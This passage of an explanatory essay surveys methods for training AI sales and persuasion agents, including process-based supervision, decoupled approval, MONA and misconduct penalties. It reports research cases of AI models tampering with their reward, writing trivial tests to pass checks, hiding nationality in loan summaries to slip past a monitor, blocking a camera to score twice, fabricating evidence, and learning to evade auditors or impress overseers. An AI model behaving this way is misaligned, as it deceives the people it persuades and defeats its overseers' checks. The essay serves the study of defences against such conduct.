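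A large penalty can make up for a small chance of a complaint, as in the earlier break-even formula, but only if it arrives in time to affect training. A company that retrained its outreach agent every month from June 2019 would have done so about 75 times before a penalty as slow as Amazon's arrived. By then it would be hard to tell which emails, or which version of the agent, had caused the harm. Regulators may never notice a firm that misleads a few hundred people a week.

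People can respond to a penalty before it arrives. In *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says*, Yuan (2025) reports that a former Amazon researcher testified that the company had made its Prime marketing clearer in response to the FTC's scrutiny. An agent rewarded only for conversions gets no signal from such scrutiny. Its developer would have to estimate the cost of a future lawsuit and subtract it from the reward, which requires a way to recognise emails that might lead to one.

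To change Amazon's behaviour, the FTC set rules for the sign-up page as well as requiring a payment. Under its order, the page must display the price, mention Prime on the button that enrols people and include a clear way to decline. Amazon has to follow these rules even if another page wins more subscribers in its tests.

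## Supervising the process instead of the outcome

In process-based supervision, an overseer rates each of the outreach agent's emails before it goes out. The replies don't affect the agent's training, just as the FTC's rules for Amazon's sign-up page apply no matter how many people subscribe.

### Ought's argument

Writing for Ought in 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun made the case for supervising the process. Ought was building an AI research assistant. They start from how people come to trust things they can't test in advance. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had launched a telescope like it before. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems in the same way. Developers would break a long task into steps that people understand, then train the model on human demonstrations or judgements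 of each step.

Process supervision can work where nobody can collect outcomes. It takes decades to find out whether a thirty-year forecast was right, but only minutes to find out whether a conversation changed someone's mind. If developers train only on outcomes, AI will therefore get better at persuasion sooner than at long-range planning. Process supervision also doesn't reward a model for gaming an outcome measure, because the measure plays no part in its training.

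Ought illustrates the difference with an AI business adviser. A company could train the adviser on the profits that followed its past recommendations, and the adviser would learn to recommend whatever had looked good in hindsight. Or the company could train it to make recommendations that a supervisor, with plenty of time and AI tools to examine them, judges to be good before the results are known.

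### Why changing a person earns nothing

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) applies this reasoning to AI systems that influence people. An assistant rewarded for its user's total satisfaction can earn more reward by making the user easier to satisfy. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical assistant that gets its user hooked on games, which makes the user's preferences more predictable.

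Suppose the user would rate a useful article 7 and a game 5, but the game makes the user rate each of the next ten suggestions one point higher. Training on total satisfaction gives the game 15 points and the article 7. If each suggestion is rewarded only for its own rating, the article scores higher, 7 to 5. The game would still change the user, but the change adds nothing to its reward, so training doesn't favour it.

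Uesato and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, not on people. They trained a language model either by rewarding correct final answers or by having it imitate worked solutions. The two methods produced similar shares of wrong answers (23.5% and 22.3%). But when the final answer was right, the model rewarded for answers had made a mistake in its working 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model that imitated solutions. One solution from the first model reached the correct number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The human raters disagreed about many of the mistakes, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

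Rewarding only outcomes is probably a bigger problem when they depend on people's reactions than it is in mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also encourages sound reasoning. But manipulating a customer can make a sale more likely, so rewarding sales can encourage manipulation. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some support for this. Models rewarded only for judging final results correctly also got better at finding the first mistake, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent on agent tasks than in mathematics.

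### Decoupled approval

Rating actions one at a time doesn't stop an agent from interfering with the ratings. Suppose an honest action earns a rating of 5. Another action deserves only 1, but it alters the scoring program to add 10 points to the next rating it records. If that rating is for the tampering action itself, the action earns 11 and training favours it over the honest one.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way round this. At each step the agent independently draws two actions from the same probabilities. It carries out one, and the overseer rates the other. Training then adjusts only the probability of the rated action. If the agent tampers half the time, the extra 10 points are added to half the ratings of each kind of action. Honest actions then average 10 points and tampering averages 6, so honesty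 keeps its 4-point lead.

The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the overseer's true rating of action k, c the error caused by whatever the agent actually did, and π(k) the probability of k. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]}_{=\,0}.$$

Here ∇log π(k) is the change to the model that makes k more likely. The error separates from the rest because the agent drew the two actions independently. It then vanishes because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising every rating by the same amount can't make every action more likely.

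The 2020 experiments used REALab, a simulated world in which an agent collects apples. The positions of some blocks store the agent's ratings, and the agent can push these blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of each action | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

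The ranges cover two learning algorithms. Rating each action separately removed most of the tampering, because the agent no longer went out of its way to reach the blocks. It still moved blocks it came across while collecting apples, but decoupling reduced this. The overseer was a program that had learned from the true rewards, so its ratings were far more reliable than a person's would be.

The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally, so it doesn't cover an action that improves its own rating in particular, as a persuasive draft does. An overseer impressed by an invented statistic in an email will rate the email highly whether or not the agent sends it. Decoupling therefore protects the scoring system better than it protects the overseer's judgement.

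### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents a method for cases where several steps together earn a reward that none of them would earn alone. For example, a sales agent might ask a question in one email and use the answer to pressure the recipient two emails later. An overseer who reads only the question may see nothing wrong with it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

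$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the pressure produces a sale, the question gets part of the credit. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) instead trains each action on

$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}.$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn to plan, because an overseer may approve of a question that will help the agent recommend the right product. But the agent gets no extra credit for the question if it later uses the answer in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

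Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. Two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In these two settings, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward affected training on the first step.

In the coding experiment, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for valid test cases even if they covered very little. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial test cases and programs that passed them but failed a separate, thorough set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own test cases but higher on the thorough set.

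In the loan test, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions, even though a second model that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged any. The first model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, but for an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that very little money was left over. The MONA model got about 70% of decisions right, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference.

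The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a simple grid in which an agent earns a point by pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees this, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in data released by Farquhar and colleagues, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate versions that counted rewards a few steps ahead. Counting more steps generally made the agent better at the task but more likely to cheat.

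These results are good evidence that MONA removes the reward for tricks that take several steps. However, the researchers designed all three settings to make such tricks easy to find, and none of them involved persuading a person.

### Leaving the reply out

A misleading email can get a reply in one step, so looking only one step ahead doesn't protect the recipient. MONA's formula still includes an immediate reward, and a developer could reasonably count the reply as that reward. If the overseer rates honest and misleading emails equally, training favours whichever kind gets more replies, and the misleading share grows just as it did before.

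The developer has to remove the reaction from the reward altogether. For the outreach agent, training could work like this:

1. The agent reads its notes on the recipient and drafts an email.
2. The overseer checks the draft against the company's product information and rates how much it would help a suitable customer decide.
3. The training program records the rating as the draft's whole reward.
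4. The company sends the email.
5. If the recipient replies, the agent reads the reply and drafts an answer, which the overseer rates separately.

The agent can still use replies to understand what a customer needs. It just isn't trained on whether they arrive.

Replies can still influence training in less obvious ways. If the company trains only on conversations that led to a sale, it selects for sales even if the overseer rated every message. Uesato and colleagues point out that imitating examples filtered by their outcomes is hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning on outcomes. Keeping whichever version of the agent gets the most replies each quarter has a similar effect.

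In the comments on a blog post about the method (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA*), Shah recommends showing an agent's overseer the immediate result of each action, to avoid simple errors such as approving a click on the wrong link. This can cause problems when the result includes another person's reaction. For an email agent, a notice that the message was sent is harmless, but if the customer's reply appears next, the overseer may start to reward replies.

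Detailed feedback isn't oversight if it comes from the people the agent is trying to persuade. In El and Zou's study, training on comments from a simulated audience that couldn't check the messages still increased most kinds of harmful content.

### Fooling the overseer

Process-based supervision gives the agent a reason to impress the overseer instead of the customer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent this. Their example is a chatbot that can earn a high rating with a single answer by agreeing with the user's beliefs.

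How much this matters depends on what the overseer notices. Suppose the overseer gives honest emails 0.8 on average. Misleading emails sound more impressive, so they earn 1 if the overseer misses the problem and 0 if the overseer spots it. If the overseer spots one in ten, misleading emails average 0.9 and training favours them. Training favours honest emails only if the overseer spots more than one in five of the misleading ones.

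An overseer is probably more likely to manage this than a busy recipient. The company can give the overseer the product's real failure rate and customer list, allow time to check each claim, and employ several overseers. The auditor of the Old Bailey games had a similar advantage over the simulated juror. The overseer doesn't have to read every email, since the company can train on a sample.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023, since updated), Steven Byrnes accepts that this kind of supervision solves the narrow problem it was meant to solve, in which an AI seeks a little power in the real world, does better at its task as a result, and so learns to seek more. But he expects the agent's explanations to its auditors to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and eventually false wherever the auditors can't check. Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the proposal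 Byrnes examines, replied that making a plan look better than it is won't lead to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree. However, a false claim that gets past the overseer can still harm someone who receives a sales email, even if no AI escapes.

The overseer may also not want to stop the agent from misleading people. If Amazon's executives had rated sign-up pages by how many subscribers they expected each one to attract, they would presumably have approved the confusing ones. An overseer who wants replies will approve a fake deadline because it gets replies, which is also why training on replies would favour it. Process-based supervision protects recipients only if the company tells its overseers to reject dishonest emails and doesn't reward them for sales.

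### What the overseer can't foresee

Silver and Sutton's objection to expert raters applies here too, because the agent won't learn good ideas that its overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning to play it.

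*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that an agent maximising its step-by-step ratings will also get the best outcome only if every action that ranks highest on the ratings also ranks highest on the outcome. For sales emails, the overseer should deliberately break this condition whenever the email most likely to get a reply is dishonest. But if the overseer rates an effective honest email below a dull one, the agent will get fewer replies unnecessarily. Potential-based shaping, a standard way to add rewards for intermediate steps, avoids this problem because it doesn't change which actions are best. For the same reason, it would still favour a misleading email if that email gets the most replies.

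Byrnes thinks supervising the process would be a severe handicap for an AI capable of transforming the economy. He imagines an agent that writes each email as if the world will end just before it presses "send" and its boss will then judge the email. The agent cares about the consequences only as far as the boss can predict them. If it is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier how hot the factory gets when it tempers steel for bolts, the boss may need to understand much of the design to see that this is the right question. Finding the proposal reasonable isn't enough, because a million other reasonable emails might not help the project.

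Byrnes also argues that overseers can't properly reward an agent for resolving its own uncertainty. If the agent asks to buy a $225 safety standard to look up the legal limit for a laser, the overseer can't easily tell whether it already knows the limit. The agent may learn to ask for information that an overseer would expect it to need, which may not be the information it lacks.

Supporters can answer that recognising a good plan is usually easier than inventing one, and that the agent can explain a strange proposal before the overseer rates it. Other AI systems could help the overseer examine the explanation. Byrnes says that his criticism assumes future AI will learn somewhat as the human brain does, and may not apply to language models. Language models already know a lot about writing and selling before anyone rates their actions, so they don't have to learn it all from an overseer.

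The objection is weaker for an outreach agent than for an aeroplane designer, because someone who knows the product can usually tell whether an email explains it accurately and clearly. They may still miss that customers prefer a shorter opening or a different example. Meta's training on clicks was designed to find those small improvements.

### Overseers who learn from results

A company could try to recover those improvements by letting its overseer learn from past replies. Farquhar and colleagues found that this sort of help can bring the original problem back. They repeated the loan test, but replaced the overseer's judgement of each summary with the score a fixed copy of the model got when it used the summary to make a decision. The model in training once again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed copy picked up the hints. Training the model to look only one step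 ahead no longer prevented this, because the rating for that step already included the result of the next one.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to the outreach agent, their list looks like this:

| Source of the rating | For a sales email |
|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan | Would this email help if I handled the rest of the sale? |
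| The overseer's forecast for the agent | Will it help if the agent carries on from here? |
| A better forecaster | What does an expert panel or a prediction market expect? |
| A simulation | How do simulated customers respond? |
| The real outcome | Did the recipient reply or buy? |

The middle row is easy to mistake for ordinary oversight. In the loan test, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. A company that used AdLlama's reward model to rate sales emails would face the same problem. The model would rate each email without using the reply to it, but it would have learned from earlier readers which phrases get clicks, including misleading ones.

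Human overseers can drift the same way. A manager who rates drafts and also sees reply rates will learn which emails get replies, and may gradually rate misleading emails higher without noticing what they have in common. To prevent this, the company could withhold reply rates from the people who rate drafts. These raters could still learn general lessons about good writing from other sources.

Heath used the camera game to test overseers that learn. Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded games, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The agent's rating was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% for MONA with a perfect overseer.

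This doesn't show that learned overseers are safe. As Heath also points out, the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to discover that it can block the camera first. The classifiers also learned from examples already labelled as cheating, and a company that could label every misleading email that reliably would have much less need for MONA.

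### Competing with outcome training

Even if process-based supervision works, a company may lose business by using it. In the earlier example, a rival willing to mislead people would get about 12% more replies.

Ought concedes that outcome-based training has historically worked better. Vision and language systems once had carefully designed parts, but developers replaced them with networks trained end to end because these performed much better. Ought says that training directly on any single measure can almost always improve performance on that measure. A commenter on the essay doubted that developers would resist the pressure to train this way once they were responsible for a working product.

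Outcomes also take little work to collect. In the mathematics experiments, a final answer took between one and four tokens (short pieces of text) to write, while a worked solution took hundreds. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the variety of the training data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from judgements of each step. Companies therefore can't count on process-based supervision to make up for its extra work by needing fewer examples.

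Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. When a commenter asked why companies weren't already using it, Shah replied that serious reward hacking was still rare and that MONA would usually lower the measured reward. Models have become much more capable since then, so that tradeoff may have changed. But a company that profits from misleading emails has little reason to regard the replies those emails get as reward hacking.

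Competition would matter less if the rules applied to everyone. Ought suggests that laws or professional norms could favour process-based systems. For example, a regulator could forbid companies from training sales agents on the replies to their emails, though it would have to inspect the training to enforce this. A ban on particular claims in the emails would be easier to enforce.

Ought also describes a compromise, in which people choose several actions that look equally good in advance and a model trained on outcomes picks among them. An overseer could approve five drafts of an email, and the company could send the one with the highest predicted reply rate. This would recover some of the benefit of learning from customers, but it would also select for misleading drafts that the overseer missed. If 1% of approved drafts are misleading and the model always ranks them highest, they make up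 4.9% of the emails sent. If the company then trains the agent to imitate those emails and repeats the process, the share rises to 22% in the second round and 72% in the third, unless the overseer learns to catch them.

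## Keeping the outcome reward and constraining it

A company that wants to keep learning from customers' replies can leave them in the reward and penalize the agent for misconduct. The agent still learns which emails customers respond to, while a checker, usually another language model, looks for false claims and pressure. No supervisor has to predict which honest email will work best, so this approach keeps much of what Silver and Sutton want from real outcomes.

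The penalty's size and timing both matter. Suppose again that honest emails get replies 5% of the time and misleading ones 6%. The company could count a reply only if the email passes the check. If the checker catches a share d of misleading emails and never flags an honest one, a misleading email earns 0.06(1 − d) on average, compared with 0.05 for an honest one. Honest emails therefore earn more once the checker catches more than one in six misleading ones.

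Alternatively, the company could subtract a penalty λ for every email the checker flags, whether or not anyone replies. If the checker also wrongly flags a share f of honest emails, honesty pays better when 0.05 − λf is greater than 0.06 − λd, or

$$\lambda\,(d - f) > 0.01.$$

With a penalty equal to one reply (λ = 1), the checker's flag rate only has to be more than one percentage point higher for misleading emails than for honest ones. This is a much easier test than if the checker only withheld the reward for a reply, which would have no effect on the 94% of misleading emails that get no reply.

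### Remedies for the fabricating prosecutor

Wei and colleagues used the sceptical juror to compare several remedies for the prosecutors that invented evidence. They began with instructions that defined 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies. Before any reinforcement learning, these instructions reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Some of the models also learned from 614 clean examples, in which the auditor found no forbidden strategy. With examples the models wrote themselves, the reductions were 19.2% and 27.2%. With examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%.

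These gains faded when the researchers then trained the models only on the juror's belief, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini kept some of their advantage. The models could still recite the rules. In one case, a horse-dealer was accused of assaulting an attorney on 3 November 1849. The prosecutor wrote "No false claims or misrepresentation" in its private reasoning, then told the juror about a threatening letter, supposedly checked against estate records and dated 1 November, "just one week before the assault". Neither the date nor the check was in the evidence, and 1 November was only two days before the assault.

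Wei and colleagues then added a penalty to the reward:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_k x_k$$

The first three terms are unchanged and add up to the rise in the juror's belief in guilt plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each x is 1 if the auditor finds forbidden strategy k anywhere in the game and 0 otherwise. The juror's belief starts at 10%, so a prosecutor can gain at most 0.9 from persuasion, and the penalties for three forbidden strategies cancel all of that gain.

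The table shows the results after 200 training steps, with instructions in every case.

| Training | Model | Fall in forbidden strategies | Rise in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Penalty only | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Penalty and GPT-5.4-mini examples | Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| Penalty and GPT-5.4-mini examples | Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

Training the models to be honest made them less persuasive than they would otherwise have been. Without the penalty or instructions, 100 steps of training had raised the two models' persuasiveness by about 76% and 132%. But combining the penalty with examples did better on both measures than the penalty alone, and these small models then balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

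The stronger model's examples probably helped because reinforcement learning can only strengthen arguments that a model sometimes makes. If a model rarely makes good honest arguments, there is little to reinforce once the penalty discourages its dishonest ones. The model's own clean examples don't teach it new arguments, and training on them made little difference to the final results.

In the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, an earlier prosecutor had invented a note and a surveillance video. Under the combination, the new prosecutor relied instead on the constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed and on the suspects' false denials. The juror's belief in guilt rose from 10% to 35% after one round and 82% after two.

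### Why distortion was harder to remove

Most of the improvement came from reducing coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe or misstating the burden of proof. Distortion, which includes inventing and misquoting evidence, was harder to remove.

One likely reason is that coercion is visible in the wording. A model can stop writing "the probability of guilt is now 98%" without using any facts about the case. To avoid distortion, it has to check each claim against the evidence, but the trained prosecutors sometimes treated their own fabrications as facts.

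The penalty also didn't grow with the number of fabrications. The auditor listed every invented claim, but the reward penalized each strategy only once per game. A prosecutor lost 0.3 for inventing a witness, and the same 0.3 for inventing a witness, a note and a video. GRPO may have weakened the penalty further, because it compares attempts at the same case. If every attempt contains a fabrication, they all lose 0.3 and the comparison doesn't change. Penalizing each false claim would give the model a reason to invent fewer.

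Wei and colleagues also tried teaching the models to recognise fabrications by adding true-or-false questions to their training. The questions covered real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and claims that earlier models had invented. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as models without this training.

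This is not very surprising, since training still rewarded fabrications that convinced the juror. Being able to identify a false claim gave the model no reason to leave it out. The penalty, by contrast, reduced forbidden strategies but did little to improve the models' ability to spot fabrications. Wei and colleagues don't report combining the two methods, which might help most with false claims that a model mistakes for true.

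### Penalising false beliefs

A list of forbidden tactics can miss a new way of misleading someone. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, instead measured what the listener ended up believing. In their main training experiment, a model tried to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house with five possible features, such as a garage or a backyard. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

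$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i |\phi_i - b_i^{\text{end}}| - \sum_i |\phi_i - b_i^{\text{start}}|\right).$$

Here φ is 1 if the house has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability the buyer gives to the house having that feature, and n is the number of messages the seller sent. If the house has no garage and the seller's hints raise the buyer's probability that it has one from 50% to 90%, the buyer's error grows by 0.4, whether the seller lied or said something true but misleading about parking.

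Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, across four tasks. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. But because belief misalignment adds up the errors in the buyer's beliefs, a seller can offset a lie with an unrelated truth. For example, raising the buyer's belief in a real backyard from 50% to 90% can cancel the error added by a lie about something else.

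The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different goals and tested them on new conversations about houses.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained for task reward and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained for low deception (best result) | 0.40 | 0.11 |
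| Imitated a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |

In the best result, deception was 77.6% lower than in the instruction-tuned version. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant loss of performance, although the task reward was about a quarter lower. Honesty may not have caused that drop, since the version trained only for task reward did no better. None of these models seems to have learned to sell through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much performance a successful seller would lose by being honest. Imitation reduced deception substantially while keeping the task reward at its original level.

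As with the prosecutors, instructions were unreliable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's belief misalignment score rose from 0.67 by default to 0.75 when it was told to be truthful.

A company would struggle to use this measure on real people because it can't see what a recipient believes after reading each email. It could survey a sample of recipients or use a language model to predict what they would conclude. Using a model is cheaper, but the result depends on how accurately the model predicts people's conclusions.

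### A negotiator with three kinds of reward

Alibaba's travel platform, Fliggy, uses an agent that phones hotel managers and asks them to lower their room prices. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, describe its reward, which combines three sources. A preference model, trained on 6,632 examples, scores each reply. A language-model judge and a set of automatic rules then adjust the score:

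$$R = R_{\text{model}}\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{100}\right)$$

E is the total from the judge and the rules, limited to the range −100 to 100. The sign is plus when the preference score is positive and minus when it is negative, so a fault always lowers the reward. For example, the judge deducts 20 points if the agent offers a service outside its job and 30 if it treats a manager's silence as consent. When the developers notice a new problem, they can add a rule or change the judge's instructions without collecting more preferences.

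Multiplying keeps the training stable, but a well-liked reply with a serious fault can still get a high reward. A reply with a preference score of 2 that treats silence as consent gets 1.4, more than a faultless reply with a score of 1.3. The largest deduction only reduces a positive score to zero, whereas Wei and colleagues' penalty can give a persuasive argument a lower reward than saying nothing.

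In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the share of calls in which the hotel responded rose from 46.7% to 58.9%, and the share of price requests that succeeded rose from 19.3% to 25.3%. That is about as good as Fliggy's human negotiators. The comparison was with an older dialogue system, so the test doesn't show how much the judge and rules contributed. Annotators wrote or chose replies that they thought would win lower prices, and the hotels' decisions weren't part of the reward, which makes this closer to process-based supervision with a commercial goal.

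The checks missed a problem in one of the replies that Zeng and colleagues praise. The agent told the manager of an e-sports hotel that several competitors nearby "have already lowered prices". According to its published instructions, the agent knew only the target and current prices and was not to make things up. The claim may have been true, but the agent seems to have had no basis for it. The training examples included a similar line about nearby hotels as the preferred reply, and the judge's listed deductions did not include one for inventing news about competitors.

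### Constraints on a real sales agent

Tannenbaum's trial of his company's sales agent, Javo, is the largest test of a constrained agent on real customers. The agent began as Qwen3-32B and was trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of its training used a reward based on real people's reactions, drawn from 190,000 pairs of replies from similar points in a conversation. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress, such as a booking or the customer saying they wanted to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left.

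The company added 34,000 examples that taught the agent not to invent discounts or product claims, to say it was an AI when asked, and to hand customers over to a person on request. In the trial, a filter also checked prices, discounts and policies before customers saw them. A second agent, GPT-5.2, had the same filter and interface.

Tannenbaum found that revenue per visitor on the 85 shopping and travel websites in the trial was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Human auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and prohibited pressure tactics in 0.01%, compared with 0.56% and 0.05% for GPT-5.2. Returns, cancellations and complaints were no higher than among visitors who had no agent.

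If Javo wrote four of the eight messages in a typical conversation, even a 0.15% rate would mean about one unsupported claim in every 170 conversations, or roughly 2,700 across the 452,000 visitors who wrote to it.

Tannenbaum also tested a version trained without the constraint examples, but only on benchmarks.

| Version | Sales score (out of 10) | Store-policy tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.73 | 65% |
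| Javo | 7.01 | 73% |
| Javo without constraint examples | 7.13 | 58% |

The constraints barely reduced sales to simulated customers, and the difference could be due to chance. Without them, training made the agent worse at tasks that require following a shop's policies. These results are encouraging for the middle position, but nobody measured how often the unconstrained agent misled customers, and it never spoke to real ones.

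Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and many of the websites in the study came through his network of clients and agencies. The study had no independent statistical review or external ethics approval. It was also not registered, although an appendix refers to deviations from a "Registered Plan". The margin for the comparison with human sales staff is 10% in the design but 7% in the results.

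The revenue figures are odd too. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2. Together, these figures imply that adding GPT-5.2 to a website reduced revenue per visitor by about 6%, although only 8% of visitors wrote to it. An independent replication would be much more useful than another trial by the company.

### What the checker doesn't see

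A penalty for misconduct works only as well as the auditor that applies it. Suppose a prosecutor can choose among three tactics, with the invented figures below. Each tactic's net gain is the rise in the juror's belief minus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the auditor flags the tactic.

| Tactic | Rise in belief | Chance of a flag | Net gain, penalty 0.3 | Net gain, penalty 0.6 |
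|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fabrication | 0.20 | 90% | −0.07 | −0.34 |
| Subtle distortion | 0.15 | 30% | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| Vivid honest argument | 0.20 | 40% | +0.08 | −0.04 |

At a penalty of 0.3, training discourages the obvious fabrication but still rewards the subtle distortion. Doubling the penalty discourages the distortion too, but also the honest argument, because the auditor often mistakes it for a dishonest one. A more accurate auditor would help with both problems.

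Williams and colleagues saw something like this. With a veto on harmful conversations, their chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them. It is harder to tell whether this happened to the prosecutors. Wei and colleagues used the same Qwen model to apply the penalty and to measure its effect, so a prosecutor that had learned to get distortions past the auditor would have looked honest.

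Human reviewers agreed with the auditor 91% of the time on the six most common forbidden strategies. This offers limited reassurance, because reviewers who start from the auditor's verdicts can easily overlook what it missed.

The rules themselves also leave gaps. None of the 11 forbidden strategies covers omission. In the stolen clothes case, one suspect's wife testified that she had carried the bag into the front room and put it on her own bed. The prosecutor trained with the penalty left this out of both rounds that Wei and colleagues published. The juror knew that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but someone reading a sales email may assume that it mentions any serious problem.

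A company could look for evasion by using a second checker that never affects training, or by having people independently compare a sample of emails with the product information. If the first checker finds fewer false claims over time but the independent check doesn't, the agent is probably learning to avoid detection. The company would still have to keep the second checker out of the reward, since the agent could learn to evade it too.

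### Limits from outside the training

The law prohibits some tactics regardless of the reward. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects anyone the system affects, including strangers it emails. But a misleading email that leads someone to waste $100 probably doesn't meet the Act's standard of significant harm, so the ban may not cover much everyday manipulation.

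The Act's disclosure rules are easier to apply. Tannenbaum notes that since August 2026 they have required AI systems that interact with people to make clear that they are AI. He cites a 2019 field experiment in which telling customers at the start that they were dealing with an AI cut purchases by more than 79.7%. An agent rewarded for sales could therefore gain a great deal by hiding that it is an AI. A legal duty to disclose stops honest companies from losing those sales to less honest rivals.

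AI companies also publish rules for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company won't allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, which would protect third parties as well as users. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI makes a more specific commitment, saying it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. This commitment covers only users, so it leaves out third parties such as the recipient of a sales email. The summary of an August 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change on third parties.

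Anthropic's rules deal more directly with people Claude doesn't act for. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest with them and to keep caring about their wellbeing. Claude can follow a business's unusual instructions if there is a plausible legitimate reason, but the more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the business gets. An instruction to invent a deadline would conflict with Claude's duty of honesty, however good the commercial reason.

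These rules describe how the companies want their own models to behave, and they don't bind a business that trains its own agent from a model anyone can download. Javo and the Old Bailey prosecutors all began as Qwen models. The software company could also train its outreach agent from a downloadable model, and would then decide whether the reward included a penalty for misleading people.
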